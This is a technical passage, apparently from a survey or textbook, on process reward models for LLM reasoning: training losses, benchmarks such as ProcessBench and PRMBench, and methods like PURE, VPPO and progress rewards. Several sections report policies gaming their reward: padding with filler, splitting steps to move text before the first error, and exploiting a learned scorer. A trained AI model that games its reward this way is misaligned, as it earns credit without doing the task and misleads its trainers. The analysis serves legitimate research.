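One alternative is to train on comparisons. In the simplest ranking loss, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the model gives two partial solutions $u$ and $v$ the scores $f(u)$ and $f(v)$. The probability that $u$ is better, and the loss when it really is, are

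$$P(u \succ v) = \sigma\big(f(u)-f(v)\big), \qquad L = -\log P(u \succ v)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If 96−15=81 scores 2.0 and 96−15=71 scores 0.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss 0.20. PQM, a scorer by Li and Li, applies the ranking idea to the *Q-values* of steps, a term from reinforcement learning for the expected result of taking a step.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so training on rankings alone does not put scores for different problems on a common scale. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) pooled solutions to different problems and measured how well each scorer ranked the correct ones at the top. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.80 for PQM and 0.85 for an ordinary classifier. A common scale matters less when all the candidates answer the same problem. In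 one such comparison on GSM-Plus, PQM was the best scorer for groups of up to 32 solutions.

Zhang and colleagues propose Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which predicts $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong given that every earlier step was right. The chance that the solution is still right after step $t$, and the chance that its first error is at step $z$, are then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1-h(k)\big), \qquad p(z) = h(z)\prod_{k=1}^{z-1}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

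For a solution with $T$ steps and a correct answer, the loss is $-\log S(T)$. For a wrong answer with a first error at step $z$, it is $-\log(1-S(T)) - \log p(z)$. If the model predicts 0.02, 0.95 and 0.10 for the steps of attempt A, $S$ is 0.98, 0.049 and 0.044 after steps 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted probability of a first error at step 2 is 0.93. The valid multiplication in step 3 can't raise the score, because $S$ never rises.

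This loss is close to the classifier's. If $q_t = 1-h(t)$, then $-\log p(z)$ is the cross-entropy with labels that stop at the first error, and $-\log S(T)$ is the cross-entropy for a solution with no errors. CRM adds the term $-\log(1-S(T))$ and uses the product $S(T)$ as the score. Zhang and colleagues report 56.6% for CRM and 54.6% for a classifier when choosing among 128 solutions on MATH500, the 500-problem test subset of MATH. Some of that gain may therefore come from how CRM combines the steps.

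The position of the first error was essential. Without the $p(z)$ term, accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, below the 44.8% that a majority vote reached with 128. Adding error positions for only a tenth of the data raised accuracy at 128 candidates to 47.6%.

CRM also treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors. Attempt B has a right answer but contains an error, so training on it would teach the scorer to accept 12×8=86. A rollout in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it causes the same problem.

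The state-propagation model of Gan and colleagues gives each step a break probability and a repair probability. If the repair probability is always zero, the model reduces to CRM's product. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the probability of validity $p_t$ at every labelled step, or on the final $p_T$ for solutions with only an outcome label. Since $p_T$ depends on every earlier break and repair probability, training on an outcome label also adjusts the predictions for intermediate steps. To limit the damage from cases like attempt B, they used outcome labels that a judging model had filtered. Forcing the repair probability to zero lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in choosing among finished solutions and by 3.3 points in beam search, where the scorer repeatedly decides which partial solutions to continue. Modelling repairs probably matters more in beam search because the search can discard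 a solution before a later step repairs it.

### Scorers that write a critique first

A scorer can also write out its check before it gives a score. For attempt A it might recompute 96−15=81, note that the solution has 71 and then answer "no" to whether the step is correct. If $a_{\text{yes}}$ and $a_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, the step score is

$$r_t = \frac{e^{a_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{a_{\text{yes}}}+e^{a_{\text{no}}}}$$

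Applying softmax to raw scores of 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no" gives "yes" a probability of 0.12. Zheng and colleagues describe a training loss with two parts, one that raises the probability of a reference critique and one that applies cross-entropy to the final score. ThinkPRM uses a limited number of step labels to fine-tune a model to write long checks. GenPRM can also write code to test a step.

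Unlike a classifier that reads the text once, such a scorer can use more computation on a difficult step. But it must generate text for every check, and Zhang and colleagues object to the amount of computation needed to run it and to the complicated training. A critique can also be wrong and still sound convincing, and training the scorer to copy reference critiques does not guarantee that its final judgment follows from the critique.

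### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

An *implicit* PRM obtains step scores without step labels or sampled continuations. Gadetsky and colleagues credit the idea to Yuan and colleagues and to Cui and colleagues, whose PRIME method uses it during reinforcement learning. It needs two language models that start out identical. One stays fixed as the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the other, $\pi_\theta$, is trained. The reward for a complete solution $y$ to problem $x$ is defined as

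$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Training needs only the outcome label $l$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$L = -\,l \log \sigma(r_\theta) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta)\big)$$

The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the reward splits exactly into one part for each step:

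$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

This is only arithmetic. It doesn't yet show that $r_t$ measures what the step contributed. To see that, let the reference model continue from step $t$ in every possible way, and average $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ over the results. The ratio for the text so far, $y_{\le t}$, is the same in every case and comes out of the average:

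$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\theta/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)} \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid x, y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{>t}\mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid x, y_{\le t})}$$

In the sum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels. What remains is the total probability of all continuations under $\pi_\theta$, which is 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

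$$\sum_{k \le t} r_k = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\theta/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right] = V_t, \qquad r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

So $V_t$ is a kind of average of the final reward over the reference model's continuations, and the step reward is the change in that average. This holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, as long as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives nonzero probability to everything $\pi_\theta$ can write.

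The important assumption is that training has made the log ratio match the real outcome reward, up to a constant for each problem, on all the continuations the reference model might write. If training has instead made the ratio higher for long solutions or certain phrases, the step rewards will be biased toward them too.

Even when the assumption holds, $\beta$ determines how the blame is divided among the steps. Suppose the real reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model has a 0.75 chance of solving the pen problem from the start. Its chance of success is 0.875 after the first step of attempt A, 0.125 after the second and 0 after the third. For a chance $p$, the formula gives $V = \beta\log\big(1+p(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big)$, apart from the constant. The step rewards are as follows.

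| Step | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 12×8=96 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| 96−15=71 | −0.72 | −0.10 |
| 71×3=213 | −0.19 | −0.90 |

With $\beta=1$, the wrong subtraction gets most of the blame. With $\beta=0.05$, a one-in-eight chance counts almost as much as certainty, so most of the blame moves to the valid multiplication that removes the remaining chance of recovery. Hard labels based on continuations misplace the blame in the same way. A large $\beta$ approaches the soft label. An implicit PRM is therefore a value model and shares the weakness of value models on attempt B.

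Zhang and colleagues found that an implicit PRM did better than an ordinary outcome scorer at choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem in one set-up (53.0% against 49.2%). It did worse in beam search with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and 100 samples (52.6% against 60.7%), so its scores seem less reliable on partial solutions.

### From step scores to one solution score

To choose among finished solutions, a program has to reduce each solution's step scores to a single number, commonly the product, the minimum or the last score. Suppose one solution to the pen problem is correct and has eight small steps that each score 0.92. The other is attempt A, whose steps score 0.98, 0.60 and 0.95, with the subtraction getting the only slightly low score of 0.60.

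| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, eight steps | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Attempt A, three steps | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Ranking by the minimum step score selects the correct solution, while ranking by the product or the last score selects the wrong one. The product is lower for the longer solution because it has more steps, and the last score doesn't account for the subtraction. But the minimum depends only on the lowest score, so five steps at 0.70 each rank above four at 0.98 and one at 0.65, although the products are 0.17 and 0.60.

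The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If each score is the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying them would count the same uncertainty several times. For example, a solution that recovers from an error could have success scores of 0.875, 0.125 and 1.0. A method that uses the last score would accept it, while one that uses the product, 0.11, would probably reject it. The Qwen team multiplied step scores, even for its scorers trained on continuations. Gan and colleagues used the last score, which in their model includes the effects of earlier breaks and repairs.

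### ProcessBench

The most direct way to test a scorer is to have it find the first mistake in a solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The models divided their text very unevenly, so another language model inserted new breaks so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning.

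The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution. Three of them marked the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more annotators to try to get three who agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement, so the benchmark probably contains too few of the most ambiguous mistakes.

A scorer must identify the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there is none. The main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero. In an evaluation by the Qwen team, a scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4% of the others. Its F1 was 7.7, whereas an ordinary average of the two accuracies would be about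 50.

The first results, from December 2024, are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* scorer, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork scorer, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen scorer trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
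| QwQ-32B-Preview as judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The two judges at the bottom are general models that reason at length before they answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, using a vote over eight samples, scored 22 points more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Part of that difference comes from other training, but the result still supports writing a critique before judging. In September 2026, Gan and colleagues reported an average of 65.8 for their 4-billion-parameter scorer. That is a good result for a small scorer that reads each solution once, but it is still far below o1-mini's score from two years earlier.

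### PRMBench

ProcessBench treats all mistakes alike, while *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests nine categories, including circular reasoning, contradictions between steps, missing conditions and confident false statements. One category uses different correct solutions to the same problem to check that the scorer does not reject an unfamiliar approach. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. For most cases, GPT-4o rewrote a correct solution from PRM800K to include a chosen type of error, whereas the errors in ProcessBench occurred naturally. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found more than 92% of the changes suitable.

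The metric, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognizing good steps and one for bad ones. Random guessing gets 50. In the 2025 results, an early Gemini reasoning model and o1-mini tied for the best overall score at 68.8, though o1-mini judged only a subset of the cases. The best dedicated scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, got 68.2. Three volunteers reached 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases.

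Many scorers were too lenient. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the good steps but caught only 21.2% of the bad ones. Redundant steps were especially hard to detect, and the dedicated scorers averaged about 50 on them. This may not be a defect, because most of these scorers were trained to judge correctness and a redundant step is usually correct.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one example, a solution about a product of cosines takes a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines, makes a mistake there and still ends with the right answer. PRMBench labels all six steps of the detour as wrong, but the formula is true and the first false value appears only in the fifth of these steps. The *Math-Shepherd* scorer gave all six between 72 and 79 out of 100, only slightly less than the valid steps before them. A scorer that treats true but useless steps as correct will lose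 points on such cases.

### Why a good best-of-N result can mislead

A scorer can do well at best-of-N selection by recognizing plausible final answers, without judging any intermediate step. It gets full credit for choosing attempt B, which reaches the correct answer despite the error 12×8=86. A scorer that rejects B because of that error loses credit if the other candidates all have wrong answers.

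On hard problems, solutions with correct final answers often contain errors in their steps. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of these solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A perfect judge of steps would reject about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that count as successes under best-of-N.

The Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels and ran both tests. The best-of-8 column shows averages over seven sets of problems.

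| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In best-of-8, all four scorers are within 1.6 points of each other, and none beats a plain majority vote, which gets 66.2%. On ProcessBench they are almost 28 points apart, and the scorer trained on human labels moves from third place to first. The team also found that in existing PRMs, the lowest score in a solution was very often the one for the final answer. If step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the solution's score then depends largely on the final answer.

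Gan and colleagues obtained a similar result when they trained their model with only one kind of label. With outcome labels alone, best-of-N accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but the ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. With step labels alone, the ProcessBench score was slightly higher, at 58.3, but beam search accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 69.5% for outcome labels alone. Outcome labels appear to teach the model to estimate the chance of success, which search needs.

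Song and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.05 between seven scorers' results on PRMBench and in best-of-8. The *Math-Shepherd* scorer got 47.0 on PRMBench, which is worse than random guessing, yet in best-of-8 it chose slightly better answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which got 65.5 on PRMBench. But the best-of-8 averages all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, so small random differences could have changed their order. The correlation shows that best-of-8 is a poor measure of a scorer's ability to find errors, but not that this ability conflicts with choosing good answers.

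### Harder problems, longer solutions and other subjects

Scorers trained on continuations transfer poorly to harder problems. The Qwen team's version scored 74.0 on GSM8K, against 68.2 for the scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels, but only 19.8 against 44.3 on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH it found 12% of the errors and accepted only 54% of the correct solutions. This fits the fact that continuation labels are wrong more often on hard problems. The human labels transferred better, although they cover only MATH. The label-free scorer of Gadetsky and colleagues improved most over its base model on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

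There is less evidence about long reasoning. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps and PRMBench solutions about 13, while current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens with many corrections. Gan and colleagues tested scorers on MATH500 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A single attempt was right 51.6% of the time. Choosing among attempts with a classifier trained only on step labels lowered accuracy to 46.0%, while using the full state-propagation model raised it to 63.3%.

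The ability to represent repairs explains little of that difference, since adding outcome labels to the ordinary classifier already raised its result to 59.9%, and a scorer trained on outcomes alone reached 62.4%. The step labels from PRM800K may be a poor match for this style of writing because they stop at the first error and describe GPT-4's shorter solutions. The distilled model's single-attempt figure is also lower than plain Qwen3-8B's 79.2% in the same test, possibly because a length limit cut off its solutions.

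A scorer's performance in a subject depends partly on whether it was trained on that subject. Song and colleagues built extra tests in physics, chemistry and biology for scorers trained mostly on mathematics. They report weaker results overall, with the average about two points lower in biology and chemistry. However, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 71.4 in chemistry and 73.7 in biology, up from 68.2 on the mathematical version, so a strong mathematical scorer can transfer well to other subjects, at least when the errors are planted.

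Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on the multi-subject data from *VersaPRM* and tested them in five of its subjects. When choosing among 64 solutions, CRM outperformed an ordinary classifier by 6.1 points in physics and 2.6 in history. This shows that the method works outside mathematics when step labels are available there, but not that a scorer can do without them. The result also has the limits of best-of-N tests described above. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists error-finding tests for other fields, including BIG-Bench Mistake for logic and MR-Ben for seven fields, among them medicine and code. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) sorts its cases by reasoning pattern, which can reveal weaknesses that an average over subjects would hide.

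## Rewarding steps during reinforcement learning

When a scorer's scores are used as rewards, the policy learns to write whatever scores well, including text the scorer rates highly by mistake. The scorer's mistakes have a more limited effect when it only ranks finished solutions, because they only change which solution it picks. How easily the policy learns to produce wrongly rewarded text depends largely on how the training program combines the step scores.

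### Adding up the scores

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with all the reward that follows it. If $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$ in a rollout of $n$ steps, the *return* from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, and the examples below set it to 1. Each token in step $t$ gets the coefficient $G_t$ minus a baseline, such as the group's average return. If only the last step has a reward, $G_t$ is the same at every step, as in ordinary GRPO.

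Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to every valid step of the pen problem and to harmless filler such as "Let us now consider the pens". In attempt A, it gives 0.1 to the wrong subtraction and 0.6 to the last line.

| Rollout | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Attempt A, three steps | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Attempt A with five lines of filler | 6.1 | 0.76 | 0.1 |

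Adding filler raises the failed attempt's score from 1.6 to 6.1, far above the correct solution's. If the first and third rollouts form a group, the baseline is 4.4. The opening of the padded failure then gets an advantage of +1.7, while the opening of the correct solution gets −1.7.

Averaging the scores only reduces the problem, since filler still raises attempt A's average from 0.53 to 0.76. *ScalePRM* (2025) compared four ways of using step judgments in training. The worst was a reward made up of 40% average step correctness and 60% overall verdict, because the policy learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps.

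The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another formula, $r_t = \log q_t$, where $q_t$ is the predicted probability that the step is correct. These rewards are never positive, so adding a step never raises the total. Three steps at 0.9 sum to −0.32, and five lines of filler, also at 0.9, lower that to −0.84. But the policy now has an incentive to use too few steps. If it puts the whole solution into one step with a score of 0.8, it gets −0.22, which is better than the total for three careful steps.

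### Using the lowest score as the return

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum in a method named PURE. If step $w$ has the lowest score in the rollout, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Existing training code expects to add up rewards, so PURE rescales the scores first and leaves the rest of the code unchanged:

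$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small temperature $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With $T=0.1$, the value used in training, attempt A's scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 become 0.0003, 0.099 and 0.004. Their sum is about 0.10, and adding five lines of filler barely changes it.

PURE protects against padding but gives little credit to the correct steps in a failed attempt. The correct product 12×8=96 gets nearly the same low return as the subtraction that ruins the solution. Cheng and colleagues accept this, arguing that the earlier steps led the policy to the worst one.

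A real rollout with three planning steps followed by six solution steps illustrates the difference. With summed rewards, the return at the first planning step was 2.54, although four of the last five steps had negative scores. The update made planning more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely. The rescaled rewards made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

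For the full experiments, the team trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to score eight rollouts for each of about 8,000 MATH problems. Runs with summed rewards collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, they averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The next table shows the averages (in percent) for runs with the minimum-based return. The last column is for runs that also used known answers for a tenth of the problems.

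| Base model | Before training | Answers only | Scorer only | Scorer and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with the scorer needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of answer-only training. The best-known result, an average of 53.3, is five points above answer-only training, but almost all of that lead comes from AMC23, a small contest set on which the score was 82.5 with the scorer and 60.0 without it. Excluding AMC23, the averages are 46.0 and 45.3. For the other two models, the lead on the remaining four benchmarks is about 3.5 points. The table uses the best saved checkpoint of each run, so it does not show what happens when a scorer-only run continues. In one such run, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy began to exploit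 the scorer at step 270.

### Rewarding progress

Another way to avoid rewarding filler is *potential-based shaping*, in which a function $\Phi$ assigns a value to each partial solution and the reward for each step is the resulting change in $\Phi$. Over a whole rollout the intermediate values cancel, so the total reward from shaping depends only on the values of $\Phi$ at the start and end.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used the chance of reaching the right answer as this value. If that chance is 0.75 at the start of the pen problem, attempt A earns the following rewards.

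| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12×8=96 | 0.75 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 96−15=71 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| 71×3=213 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |

Filler that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns no reward. If the reward for each step were instead its chance of success, every line of filler after 12×8=96 would earn another 0.875. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that maximizing total progress leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original reward, regardless of which policy's chances of success are used to measure progress. They also proved that using the chances themselves as step rewards can lead to a worse policy.

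An incorrect step can still make progress toward the answer. In attempt B, suppose that 12×8=86 lowers the chance of a correct final answer to 0.05. The second false step, 86−15=81, cancels the error and raises the chance to 0.95, so it earns +0.90, more than any valid step in either attempt. Setlur and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because they want process rewards to serve the final answer, and they say a policy may need incorrect steps to find it.

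### Why another policy measures the progress

The policy that continues the partial solutions to measure these chances is the *prover*, written $\mu$. It would be natural to use the policy $\pi$ itself, but that adds nothing to the expected update. Let $Q^\pi$ be the policy's chance of success after a step and $V^\pi$ its chance before, and let $A^\mu$ be the progress under the prover. The combined reward for a step is

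$$Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress reward. If $\mu = \pi$, then $A^\mu = Q^\pi - V^\pi$ and the expression becomes $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$. The last term is the same for every step the policy could take at that point, so it works as a baseline. What remains is the outcome signal multiplied by a constant.

A useful prover must succeed more often after good steps than after bad ones. One way to get such a prover is to give the policy $K$ tries and count a success if any of them is right, which raises the chance of success from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^K$. On a hard problem, for example, a single try might succeed 10% of the time after a useful step and 2% of the time after a useless one.

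| Tries | After the useful step | After the useless step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With 256 tries, the prover succeeds from almost any point, so its success rate is nearly the same after either of the two steps. Setlur and colleagues found that using strong provers' chances of success as the reward led to policies that only rephrased the question, because the prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing. They proved that the improvement from one update grows with the variance of the prover's progress values across the policy's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore still help.

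They trained scorers to predict progress and tested them on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Compared with reinforcement learning on outcome rewards alone, the progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies. The policies also solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The sixfold saving doesn't include the prover's continuations that the team had to sample to train the scorers.

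### A scorer that keeps learning

The progress scorers stayed fixed while the policy changed. PRIME, by Cui and colleagues, uses an implicit PRM as its scorer and updates it throughout training with only outcome labels. In each round, the policy generates rollouts and a program checks their answers. The scorer then trains on those results, and the policy trains on a combination of the outcome rewards and the scorer's step rewards. If the policy starts using a phrase that the scorer overrates, the rollouts containing it will often fail the check, and training the scorer on the next round of labels will lower the phrase's score.

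This correction requires a known answer for every problem. Cheng and colleagues compared a published PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 48.9% over the five benchmarks, with their answer-only run, which averaged 48.3%. The two used different training recipes, so the small difference doesn't measure the value of the step rewards.

### Rewarding the part before the first error

PURE and similar methods use the scores as quantities to maximize. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scorer only to locate the first error. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives every token of a correct rollout the value 1. In a failed rollout, tokens before the first error get $\alpha = 0.5$ and the remaining tokens get 0. VPPO averages these values over each rollout's tokens, then over the group, and subtracts the result from each token's value.

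If all steps in the earlier group of four attempts count as equally long, the rollout averages are 1 for attempt B, 0.17 for attempt A, 0.25 for the failure that left out the pens given away and 0.33 for the failure that contained 81+3=84. The group average is about 0.44.

| Tokens | Ordinary GRPO | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 12×8=96 in the three failures | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| From the first error on, in the failures | −0.25 | −0.44 |
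| 12×8=86 in attempt B | +0.75 | +0.56 |

The correct product now gets a small reward, but the false product in B still gets a large one because VPPO doesn't check the steps of rollouts with right answers. If B were another copy of attempt A, every attempt in the group would fail and the model would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO, but VPPO would still give about +0.27 to the good openings and −0.23 to the rest.

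In a sample of 3,000 failed rollouts, Liu and colleagues found at least one correct step in 88%, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first error. On eight of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME contest, all 32 attempts failed, but continuing from the error-free openings of those attempts produced at least one correct solution. The researchers conclude that many failures come from a wrong turn in an otherwise sound attempt. However, 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings can total 1,024 further attempts, so a fair test would compare them with the same number of fresh attempts.

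Across eight mathematics benchmarks, VPPO scored higher than GRPO with all three models: 35.4% against 33.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 38.0% against 36.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and 44.8% against 42.9% for Qwen3-4B. Each training step took about 1.1 times as long. A simpler method that added the average step score to the outcome reward did worse than GRPO with all three models. VPPO's gains are modest, but the comparison suggests that the first-error position is a safer signal than the raw scores. VPPO also raised pass@128 on two AIME contests by 2.5 to 6.6 points, so it helped the policy find solutions it had rarely reached.

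The first version of VPPO had its own loophole. The policy had to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. It learned to split the line containing the error into many small steps, most of them correct, so that more of its text came before the error. The final version withholds the reward from the end of the good opening, over a stretch as long as the problem statement. That would leave nothing to reward in a solution as short as attempt A. Liu and colleagues say a more principled remedy is still needed.

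### Step rewards without a trained scorer

It is also possible to compute the chance of success during training, with no scorer to train or exploit. Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, did this for questions about videos. Each step's score $c_i$ is its soft label from four continuations by the current policy. The process reward is the average over at most six steps:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i$$

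For attempt A this gives $(0.875+0.125+0)/3 = 0.33$, whereas the outcome reward is 0. The paper describes this as dense credit assignment, but GRPO then turns the average into one advantage for the whole rollout, so the correct product and the wrong subtraction get the same coefficient. The method can rank a nearly correct attempt above one that is far off, but it can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones within an attempt.

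Rewards below 0.5 also count as failures, and the policy gets a small penalty instead. Attempt A would lose its partial credit. If it repeated "There are 96 pens" three times before the subtraction, and the repetition didn't change the chance of success, the average would rise to 0.60 and pass the threshold. The six-step limit restricts this kind of padding but doesn't prevent it.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 59.7% on four video benchmarks after training on the process reward, compared with 57.6% after training on the outcome reward and 56.3% before either kind of training. Training on a mixture of the two rewards reached only 57.9%. It is unclear why adding a correct signal would remove most of the gain, so the result needs repeating. The name "process-only" for the best run is slightly misleading, because every step score depends on comparing answers with an answer key. With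 four rollouts per question, up to six steps per rollout and four continuations per step, the method can need 96 continuations per question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation may cancel the savings from using less training data.

### The case against step scorers

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly with rewards based on checks a program could run. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the model being trained can exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes extra resources and complicates training. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that PRMs are good at ranking finished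 answers.

The later work only partly answers these objections. VPPO defines steps by asking the policy to number them, and the policy then exploited the numbering. *ProcessThinker* avoids learned labels but has to generate continuations instead. PURE made a fixed scorer take longer to exploit and found that a few known answers could limit the exploitation, but runs that used only the scorer still failed in the end. These experiments did show gains, but in models of at most 9 billion parameters and mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. They don't show that a large training run would benefit enough to justify the added complexity.

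*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, find errors in solutions better than many models trained specifically to score steps. This agrees with the results on *ProcessBench* for judges that reason at length, and with those for the scorer that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers.

But the ability to recognize an error doesn't by itself change the training signal. Even if a policy could detect the false subtraction in attempt A, every token in that attempt would still get the same negative coefficient unless the training method used the policy's judgment to assign credit. The same paper reports that when such models ranked their own solutions to difficult problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were correct. The argument is stronger against training a separate scorer than against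 supervising steps.

### Whether outcome supervision needs more data

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie asked how much more data a learner needs if it receives only the total reward of each rollout. In their main setting, a policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has already produced $n$ rollouts of $H$ steps. The learner searches a class $\mathcal{R}$ of step-reward functions for the function $\hat r$ whose sums over each rollout best match the observed totals. It can then train on $\hat r$ as if somebody had labelled the steps.

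The result depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the old data represent the behavior of the policy under evaluation. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches situation $s$ and takes step $a$ there. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies at any step:

$$C(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}$$

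Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward under the learned function. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

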